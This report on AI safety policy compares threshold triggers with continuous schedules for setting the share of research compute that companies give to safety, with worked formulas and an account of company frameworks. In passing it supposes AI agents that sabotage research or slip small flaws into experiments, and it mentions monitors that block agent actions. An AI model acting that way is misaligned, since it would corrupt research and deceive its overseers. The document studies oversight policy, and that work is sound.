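# Continuous schedules and threshold triggers for the safety share of automated AI research

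## The safety share, the signals and the two kinds of rule

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The paper counts safety and security research as part of this work, alongside capabilities research, which aims at stronger systems. Automated AI research means using AI systems for any of these stages, from suggesting a hypothesis to running the whole sequence. The more of this work a company automates, the more its research output depends on how it divides its computing power ("compute"), and someone has to decide how much of it goes to safety.

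A company can fix the safety share in advance or tie it to measured signs that AI systems are becoming dangerous. The two basic ways to tie it to these signs are threshold triggers and continuous schedules. Under a threshold trigger, the share jumps to a new level when a measurement crosses a set value. Under a continuous schedule, it changes gradually as the measurement changes.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

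Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the latest figures. By November 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

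Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also rates whole tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Pistillo and colleagues note that people still set the broad research directions and make the major decisions to go ahead or stop.

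At least some safety research can be automated too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap on the task in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But this was a single problem with a clear score. Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, so extra compute may not produce safety progress at a similar rate on problems without a score.

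### The safety share and its denominators

The safety share is the fraction of AI research labour and compute that goes to making AI systems safe. Compute is easier to count than labour, and as agents take over from people, a company gets more of its research labour by running agents on compute. However, a percentage of compute means little unless the total is specified.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) starts with a hypothetical laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The same allocation gives a safety share of 5 percent when measured against all compute, and 5 / (50 + 5), or about 9 percent, when measured against research compute.

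The numerator needs to be defined as carefully as the denominator. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, and give a made-up example. In it, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the total and other research 4 percent. The rest is used to serve customers, is used to run classifiers that check for misuse (4 percent), or sits idle. If the "other research" is all safety research, the safety share is 4 percent of all compute and 4/68, or about 6 percent, of research compute. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety research too nearly doubles the share of research compute, to 8/72, or about 11 percent, with no change in how the compute is used.

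Some work is harder to classify because safety research can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute. A company using their convention would report a lower safety share than one that counts half of each mixed project as safety. Either convention can work in a rule that adjusts the share, as long as the convention stays the same while the rule is in force.

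A share also doesn't show how fast the absolute amount of safety compute is growing. Installed compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a laboratory that holds its safety share at 5 percent doubles its safety compute in that time. Raising the share adds to that growth.

### What is known of actual shares

Gan cites a real safety share from Anthropic, about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026 in which the company proposed that laboratories measure three things, including how they allocate compute. Business Today reports that in the sample week, 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for all AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for research and development driven by AI systems. The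 12 percent figure is more relevant to automated research, though the 6 percent figure is more widely cited.

Both numbers are probably underestimates. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that Anthropic classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Some safety research also relies more on human expertise than on chips, so counting compute understates the effort behind it, though this should matter less as agents replace people. The numbers are also rough. Gan points out that the 6 percent rests on best-effort labels for a single week. It cannot show a trend and does not cover other companies.

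Some news reports already misstate what these percentages measure. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" goes to safety monitoring, omitting that the figures cover only research compute. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), presents the 12 percent as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used, while Soni and Business Today both present it as a safety share.

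How far off the Bloomberg version is depends on research's share of all compute. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers take at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If research takes 70 percent of all compute, to pick an illustrative figure, then 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of all compute. A firmer conversion would need accounts by type of work, but Anthropic's registration statement, as Gan quotes it, describes compute that the company plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

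The safety share can also be measured as a fraction of published research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other topics. This method captures what companies choose to publish, which may differ a good deal from what they work on. It is also hard to compare a paper in an index with a post on a company's front page.

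### Signals

A signal is a measured quantity that indicates how close AI systems are to being dangerous. It could be a score on a capability test or the extent of research automation. Chan and colleagues list 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects, including researchers' use of time, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, and the distribution of compute.

Anthropic's automation figure is the best-documented public candidate. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. It is awkward that Claude rated its own automation, because the figure might one day be used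 to set how much compute goes to checking Claude.

The figure also went from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so a rule that reset the safety share once a year could have missed the whole rise.

Even an accurate measure of automation is only indirect evidence of danger, because it shows how much work Claude leads but not whether Claude would do that work faithfully. Counts of bad behaviour seem more direct, but changes in them can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August 2026. If that rate doubled, the agents might have become worse or the monitor stricter. Different signals can also conflict. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls those releases "patchy" and judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting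 automated research.

### The two rules as formulas

Both rules are response functions, meaning each turns a signal reading x into a safety share s(x). The base share b applies when the signal is low, and J is the full rise above b.

A threshold trigger with its threshold at T is

s(x) = b, if x is below T

s(x) = b + J, if x is at or above T

A continuous schedule is any function s(x) = f(x) without jumps. The simplest useful one is a ramp that starts at a lower reading L and ends at an upper reading U:

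s(x) = b, if x is below L

s(x) = b + J × (x − L) / (U − L), if x lies between L and U

s(x) = b + J, if x is above U

The slope of the ramp is J / (U − L), the number of points of share that each point of signal adds.

A ramp centred on T gets closer to a threshold trigger as it narrows. If the full rise is 35 points, the ramp's slope is 0.7 at a width of 50 signal points, 3.5 at a width of 10, and 35 at a width of 1. The ramp and the trigger give the same share outside the ramp's width, so as the width shrinks towards zero, the only reading at which they still differ is T, where the ramp is halfway up and the trigger has already jumped. If nobody can measure the signal to within a point, a ramp one point wide is in practice a threshold trigger.

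A series of steps can also approximate a ramp. If we divide a ramp with a total rise of J into n equal stretches and raise the share by J/n at the end of each, the resulting staircase never falls more than J/n below the ramp. For a rise of 35 percentage points, five steps keep the share within 7 points of the ramp, and 35 steps keep it within 1.

Gan's simulations include rules from both ends of this range. His "two-stage" rules are threshold triggers that switch the compute shares once, at a capability milestone. His "segment" rules are staircases that hold the shares constant within each of six or twelve stretches of capability. A real continuous schedule would probably be a staircase too, because a company reads its signals and reassigns its chips at intervals. Dean and Larsen, for instance, imagine a disclosure every two weeks. In practice, the rules differ in the size of their largest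 single jump and in how much of the signal's range the whole rise is spread over.

No laboratory is known to publish a formula of either kind. Company safety frameworks contain thresholds, but crossing one mostly triggers safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on release, rather than changing how research effort is divided. Similarly, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers monitoring, internal controls and outside audits, but Gan observes that it sets no compute for safety research. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to alignment in 2023, but that share was fixed regardless of any signal.

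### The running example

No real rule exists, so the calculations use an invented one. Every number in this example is made up, and none is an estimate of where danger lies or a recommendation about how much safety research is enough.

The signal runs from 0 to 100, and higher readings mean more danger. The safety share is a share of research compute, and its base is 5 percent.

Rule A is a threshold trigger. The share stays at 5 percent while the signal is below 60 and jumps to 40 percent at 60.

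Rule B is a continuous schedule. The share stays at 5 percent up to a reading of 30, rises in a straight line to 40 percent at 80, and stays there. Between 30 and 80, each additional point of signal raises the share by 0.7 percentage points, so the formula is s(x) = 5 + 0.7 × (x − 30).

| Signal reading | Rule A: safety share | Rule B: safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or below | 5% | 5% |
| 40 | 5% | 12% |
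| 50 | 5% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 25.3% |
| 60 | 40% | 26% |
| 70 | 40% | 33% |
| 80 or above | 40% | 40% |

The safety share is higher under Rule B between 30 and 60, and higher under Rule A between 60 and 80. Moving from 59 to 60 raises the share by 35 points under Rule A and by 0.7 points under Rule B.

If the signal climbs steadily from 30 to 80, the safety share averages 19 percent under Rule A and 22.5 percent under Rule B, so part of any advantage for B could come simply from its higher average share. Lowering A's threshold to 55 would make the averages equal.

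Neither rule specifies whose compute is cut when the safety share rises. Suppose research takes 55 percent of all compute and customers take 45, as in Gan's starting split. At the base safety share of 5 percent, safety research uses a little under 3 percent of all compute and capability research about 52 percent. If the safety share rises to 40 percent and the research total stays at 55, safety research grows to 22 percent of all compute and capability research falls to 33. If the company instead keeps capability research at its old level, safety research must grow to about 35 percent of all compute, and the customers' portion falls from 45 percent to about 13.

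## How threshold triggers work

To use Rule A, a company would have to choose a capability to watch, set a threshold for it, set a warning level below that, test at intervals, decide who declares a crossing, and fix in advance what happens next. AI companies already make these choices in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their thresholds trigger safeguards rather than a safety share, but the mechanism is the same.

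A threshold trigger is a type of if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. A developer promises to have risk mitigations Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the mitigations are not ready. For a trigger that sets the safety share, Y would be the new share of automated AI research devoted to safety.

### From a capability to an action

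The capability that sets off a trigger has to be specific enough to test. Karnofsky calls such a capability a "tripwire", and his example is a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He then defines the vague terms. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. Anyone designing a trigger for automated research would have to define a phrase like "dramatically faster progress" just as precisely.

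Nobody can run the weapons test directly, because that would mean making the weapon. Evaluators instead use easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails these tasks probably lacks the tripwire capability, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests indicate the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Google DeepMind similarly uses "alert thresholds" as warnings that a model may soon reach one of the company's capability levels.

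How far below the threshold the warning level should sit depends on how often the company tests. Suppose the signal rises by at most r points a month and the company tests every d months. A model that reads just under the warning level W at one test can read at most W + r × d at the next. To be sure of a warning before the signal reaches the threshold T, the company needs

W ≤ T − r × d

With Rule A's threshold of 60, a rise of 3 points a month and a test every three months, the warning level can be no higher than 51. If the rise speeds up to 6 points a month, the company has to lower the warning level to 42 or test every six weeks. This only guarantees that the company notices before the threshold is reached, and doesn't include the extra time needed to expand safety work.

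Test results can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. The testers may have prompted the model badly or withheld useful tools, or the model may have memorised similar tasks in training. To avoid understating a model's abilities, Karnofsky proposes giving experienced researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can out of it. This makes each test slower and more expensive, which is a reason to test less often.

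The company itself then usually decides whether a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before internal use and again before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders have played a smaller role in judging automated research than in judging other dangers. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the company's framework, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

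### Why companies commit in advance

Karnofsky's main argument is that people can agree on an if-then commitment while disagreeing about how soon the danger will come. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year expects the commitment to require strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than testing.

A commitment also gives evaluators something definite to test for, and it helps companies plan. If a company expects to reach the tripwire in two years, it knows which safeguards it needs by then and can hire for them. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic saying that its safety and security teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for the next level of its policy. So a threshold can change how a company uses its resources before any model crosses it, if the company believes it will have to keep the commitment.

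A company still has to decide where to set the level. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, which limit the acceptable likelihood of a given harm, and use them to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but they advise relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions because risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability.

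Suppose a company bases its threshold on a decision that automated research may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. It estimates that at some level of automation, there is a 1 in 50 chance per year that AI agents seriously sabotage its research, and a 1 in 10 chance that such sabotage ends in catastrophe. The resulting risk is 1 in 500 per year, twice the limit, so the company must either set its threshold at a lower level of automation or improve its safeguards until the risk halves.

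The arithmetic is easy, but both estimates would be guesses, because there is no record of past catastrophes from automated research to check them against. The company would still have to state its assumptions, which others could then dispute.

### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's are in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (published in February 2026 and since clarified), and Google DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

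| Level | What counts as a crossing | What a crossing requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
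| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024 | Safeguards that the company sets out in its roadmap and risk reports, with no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighter security, and a reasoned case that the risk is manageable before large-scale internal use |
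| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost | Still tighter security, and the same reasoned case |

OpenAI may soon change its thresholds. Constantin reported in August that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Even a short definition can be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and clarified the definition in version 3.1. These two thresholds can differ greatly because research also depends on compute. If progress grew with the square root of research labour, doubling researchers' productivity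 would speed up progress by only about 41 percent, and doubling the rate of progress would require quadrupling productivity.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a larger speed-up. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that waiting for a fivefold acceleration to last several months would allow about three years of progress before the company had to act. This figure depends on the length of "several months", which the framework doesn't specify. At five times the old speed, seven months gives 35 months of progress, close to the critique's estimate, while three months gives only 15. The objection applies only to the measure of past speed. OpenAI could declare a crossing sooner if it judged that it had a superhuman research scientist, though that criterion is harder to define.

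The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that its models can succeed half the time on tasks that take people two months. This trigger would be easier for outsiders to check, but evaluators would need a large set of two-month tasks, which are expensive to build, and reliable estimates of how long people take on them.

### Declaring a crossing under uncertainty

OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed without being sure that it was. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

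The same question arose one level higher on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. After further evaluations, the company declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage.

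The 25 days between the warning and the declaration gave OpenAI some time to prepare, which it needed because its framework was incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Constantin puts the compute overhead of the monitoring OpenAI added in 2026 at about 20 percent. Whether this raised OpenAI's safety share depends on whether monitoring counts as safety research. The same question applies to the misuse classifiers in Dean and Larsen's example.

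On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Early that month, it had warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon do so. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also acknowledged it had not always immediately noticed a significant acceleration in its model development. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

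Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Companies can truthfully publish the same threshold and still act at very different readings, depending on the standard of proof they use. Suppose the threshold in the running example is 60 and a reading can be wrong by up to 8 points either way. A company that waits until it is certain of a crossing acts at a reading of 68, while one that acts when it can no longer rule out a crossing does so at 52. If readings were exact but the signal was rising by 3 points a month, a company that acted on a six-month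 forecast would act at 42.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to show with certainty that a particular model lacks a tripwire capability. Taken literally, a standard that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" such a capability could cover almost any strong model, so the company would still have to decide how much doubt is enough to set off the trigger.

Anthropic did move some resources around the time of its declaration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this delay let the company move more staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security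 issues. This resembles what a threshold trigger on the safety share would do, but Amodei presented the delay as a proactive choice, and the waiting period applies to every new frontier model regardless of any signal.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

The published proposal closest to a threshold trigger on the safety share comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The institute's response, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), calls the word "pace" vague and proposes defining it as an if-then rule.

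To set up a threshold trigger, someone specifies which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds through careful analysis. If a threshold is exceeded, companies get incentives to move resources out of those activities. They can use the resources to make further automation safer, through work on the models themselves or on society's resilience. They can also use them to spread the use of existing AI, for instance by serving more customers or developing new applications.

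Compute taken from capability research is certain to increase safety work only if it goes to safety research. In Gan's starting split, research uses 55 percent of all compute and safety research gets 5 percent of that, or 2.75 percent of the total. If a company moves 20 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research, the safety share of research compute rises from 5 to about 41 percent. If it moves them to serving customers instead, research shrinks to 35 percent of all compute and the safety share rises to about 8 percent, although safety research gains no compute. Both moves would comply with the proposal and slow capability research by the same amount.

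The task of setting the thresholds would fall to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The Institute for Progress offers some candidates in a note:

- a set amount of capability improvement over time, for example on reasoning tests that models have not yet mastered
- an AI system that develops an efficient attack on a major, widely used form of encryption
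- the use of an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than some amount of investment
- a set result on a company's internal tests for misalignment, or incidents of misalignment that together cause a given amount of harm over a period

None has a number attached, and the note adds that they are "not as actual proposals for thresholds".

The first candidate, a trigger based on the pace of improvement, would already be hard to apply. The institute reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend in capabilities with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The trigger might have gone off on Anthropic's measurements but not on Epoch's.

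The institute also suggests no figure for the size of the response, though CAISI's guidelines would cover the appropriate division of resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. It leaves open what the incentives would be, how companies should choose between safety work and wider use, and when resources could move back. The proposal is also unclear about what crossing a threshold would trigger. In the summary, a crossing leads to incentives for reallocation, whereas in the detailed recommendation it triggers "consideration of efforts to reallocate".

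This is partly deliberate. The institute does not think current automation justifies using such a rule, and it sees planning as the main value of the guidelines. It also hopes, as Karnofsky argues, that concrete thresholds will let people who disagree about the likely speed-up reach a compromise. But such a compromise depends on the numbers, which no one has yet had to agree on.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the mechanism

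A good threshold turns a difficult judgement into a yes-or-no question. To audit Rule A, an outsider needs to know whether the signal has reached 60 and what the safety share is. Small disputes about the signal are harmless while it is well below 60, since the rule sets the share at 5 percent whether the reading is 40 or 45. The company can also plan the whole move in advance, including which projects would lose compute and which safety teams would receive it, and settle internal disagreements about these changes while they are still hypothetical.

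Existing thresholds achieve only part of this. Anthropic had to clarify what it meant by doubling progress, and OpenAI was still working out its response to Critical capabilities when Astra approached that level. Better drafting could fix these problems, which stem more from the wording than from the mechanism, but even a perfectly drafted trigger would have other weaknesses.

The rule requires nothing until the signal reaches the threshold. Under Rule A, the signal can climb from 30 to 59 without raising the safety share. A company may hire and plan as it nears the threshold, as Anthropic did, but the rule does not require it to. If the company also raised the share at its warning level, the share would rise in two steps, which is somewhat closer to a continuous schedule. Karnofsky himself thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents. Automated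 research could well go wrong in this way, for instance if AI agents introduced minor flaws into many experiments and no single flaw was large enough to cross a threshold.

The size of the jump is also fixed in advance. Rule A raises the share to 40 percent whether the signal rises to 60 or to 95, and whether or not the safety teams have good uses for so much compute. A company can avoid this by choosing its response only when the threshold is crossed. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, left the choice of safeguards for each capability level to the company's case-by-case judgement. But then outsiders can't tell beforehand how the company will respond, and the company must again argue about the response when it is most tempted to weaken it.

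Someone has to choose a trigger's threshold before the danger is well understood. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower values mean better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures, which are logarithms of perplexity on OpenAI's internal data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

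Perplexity is a precise measurement, but Pachocki concedes that it does not correspond directly to performance on tasks, that developers use different test data, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Developers would commit to not crossing the perplexity limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would therefore have to agree on a number before anyone had seen what a model at 0.7 can do.

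## How continuous schedules work

A company using a continuous schedule doesn't have to agree on one decisive level of danger, but it has to choose more numbers. Rule A needs only three, while Rule B needs a floor (5 percent), a starting point (a reading of 30), a slope (0.7) and a cap (40 percent). A working version would probably also need a window for averaging the readings and a limit on how fast the share may change.

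### The parts of a schedule

The floor is the minimum share that safety research gets, whatever the signal's reading, so it matters most if the signal misses a danger. The starting point and the slope determine how early the share rises. If the company didn't start raising the share until the reading reached 50 and still wanted to reach the cap at 80, the slope would have to increase from 0.7 to about 1.2.

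A cap makes sense if extra compute eventually adds little. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes, rather than measures, that half of a laboratory's learning at a 5 percent safety share needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of that share. Raising the share to 100 percent, a 20-fold increase, would then make learning only 2.74 times as fast.

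Averaging the signal smooths out noise but makes the share lag when the signal rises. If the last three monthly readings are 54, 57 and 60, their average is 57, and Rule B gives 23.9 percent instead of the 26 percent it would give for the latest reading alone. If the signal rose at the same rate over the previous three months, a six-month average gives about 20.8 percent.

A limit on the rate of change has a similar drawback. Suppose the share may rise by at most 2 percentage points a month. When the signal rises by 3 points a month, Rule B's formula adds 2.1 points to the share, so the company nearly keeps up. When the signal rises by 6 points a month, the share falls another 2.2 points behind the formula each month. The same limit would also make a threshold trigger gradual. Under Rule A, the share would take 17.5 months to rise from 5 to 40 percent after the signal crossed the threshold.

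### Straight lines, S-curves and power laws

A schedule can rise from 5 to 40 percent between readings of 30 and 80 without following a straight line. Let z be the fraction of that range the signal has covered, so z = (x − 30) / 50. Three possible response functions are

straight line: s = 5 + 35z

S-shaped: s = 5 + 35 × (3z² − 2z³)

power law: s = 5 + 35z²

| Signal reading | Straight line (Rule B) | S-shaped | Power law |
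|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 19% | 17.3% | 10.6% |
| 60 | 26% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| 70 | 33% | 36.4% | 27.4% |

The S-curve is the closest of the three to a threshold trigger. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 55, where each point of signal adds 1.05 points of share. It might suit a company that has a rough idea of where the danger begins.

Under the power law, most of the rise in the safety share comes at high signal readings, and the last 10 points of signal add 12.6 percentage points to the share. An exponent below 1 would put most of the rise at low readings. With an exponent of one half, the share would already be about 21 percent at a reading of 40.

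If the signal climbs steadily from 30 to 80, the safety share averages 22.5 percent under both the straight line and the S-curve, but 16.7 percent under the power law. The power law therefore gives safety a smaller share over the whole climb, as well as raising that share later. To bring the power law's average up to 22.5 percent, the company would have to raise its cap to 57.5 percent.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that extra time is worth most late in the process, when going too fast is riskier and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. This favours a late rise in the safety share. But safety knowledge gained early can protect every later model, and diminishing returns make it wasteful to crowd the work into the last few months. The best shape for the schedule depends on how danger grows as the signal rises.

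### Feedback and swings

Safety and capability research compete for compute, so raising the safety share can slow the growth of the signal that determines it. Suppose the signal measures the level of capability and rises by 3 points a month at the base share of 5 percent. Suppose also that total research compute is fixed and that progress is proportional to the compute capability research gets. When the safety share reaches 40 percent, capability research gets 60 percent of the compute instead of 95 percent, and the signal rises by only 1.9 points a month. Under Rule B, the signal takes 20.8 months to rise from 30 to 80, compared with 16.7 months at a constant 5 percent share.

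The real slowdown could well be smaller than 37 percent. If the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, the same cut slows research by about a fifth.

The share doesn't swing in this example because a level of capability rarely falls, but a reporting delay makes the share lag. Anthropic published its July 2026 automation figures in September. With a two-month delay and a signal rising by 3 points a month, Rule B's share would always be 4.2 points too low.

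The safety share can swing up and down only if it follows a signal that can fall, such as the pace of progress or an estimate of monthly risk. Suppose a company reads such a signal at the end of each quarter and uses it to set the next quarter's safety share. The reading is 64 when the share is 5 percent, and it drops by 1 point for each percentage point added to the share. The table compares Rule B with a steeper schedule, which raises the share from 5 to 40 percent as the reading rises from 30 to 55, a slope of 1.4.

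| Quarter | Rule B: reading | Rule B: next share | Steep schedule: reading | Steep schedule: next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 28.8% | 64 | 40% |
| 2 | 40.2 | 12.1% | 29 | 5% |
| 3 | 56.9 | 23.8% | 64 | 40% |
| 4 | 45.2 | 15.6% | 29 | 5% |
| 5 | 53.4 | 21.4% | 64 | 40% |

Under Rule B, the safety share swings less and less and settles at 19 percent. Under the steep schedule, it jumps between the floor and the cap indefinitely, as it would under Rule A. No safety team could grow eightfold and shrink again every other quarter.

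The size of the swings depends on the slope multiplied by the effect of one point of share on the next reading. Each swing is smaller than the last if this product is below 1, but if it is above 1, the swings grow until the share hits its floor or cap. The effect of one point used here is invented, and a company would probably have to run its rule for several quarters to estimate the real one.

The swings also depend on the delay. If the company could continuously adjust the share to an up-to-date reading, the steep schedule would settle at about 24.8 percent. With quarterly readings, the company can get close to this by moving only halfway to the formula's share each time. Its shares would then be 22.5, 25.3 and 24.7 percent, but its response in the first quarter would be weaker. Limiting the change to 6 percentage points per quarter works less well here. It shrinks the swing, but the share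 still ends up alternating between 21.4 and 27.4 percent.

### Risk ceilings and compute floors

A risk ceiling is a continuous schedule whose signal is an estimate of the danger itself. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could cap the existential risk each frontier company may create, for example at 1 percent per month, and have third-party assessors estimate that risk. Gan turns this idea into an explicit rule for dividing compute.

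In his model, the hazard is the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it yet. Part of it comes from operating the current model ("state hazard") and part from advancing to a stronger one ("step hazard"). The step hazard per month is proportional to the pace of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

While the hazard is below the ceiling, the laboratory divides its compute as usual. Once full speed would take the hazard over the ceiling, the laboratory slows down just enough to stay at it:

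pace = (ceiling − state hazard) / step hazard at full speed

Here a pace of 1 is full speed, and both hazards already account for the protection from safety knowledge. The laboratory moves the freed compute to safety research and leaves the customers' portion unchanged.

For example, suppose the ceiling is 5 percent a month, the state hazard is 3 percent and the step hazard at full speed is 4 percent. The total hazard at full speed would be 7 percent, so the laboratory has to slow to half pace. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so half pace takes a quarter of the capability compute. Starting from Gan's usual split, capability research falls from 50 to 12.5 percent of all compute and safety research rises from 5 to 42.5 percent. Safety's share of research compute rises from about 9 to 77 percent.

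Once the hazard reaches the ceiling, the safety share can rise very steeply, though it doesn't jump. If the state hazard were 1.2 percent, the hazard at full speed would exceed the ceiling by only 0.2 percentage points. The laboratory would slow to 95 percent of full speed, and safety research would grow from 5 to 9.9 percent of all compute. Assessors probably couldn't estimate the risk of losing control to within 0.2 points, so errors in their estimates could easily double or halve the safety share.

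Safety research also lowers the hazard, so this signal can fall, and late estimates could make the safety share swing. Gan's simulated laboratory avoids both problems because it has exact, immediate values for the hazard, which he acknowledges is an idealisation. If the state hazard alone exceeds a ceiling, halting capability research isn't enough to meet it, and the company would have to withdraw the model or restrict its use.

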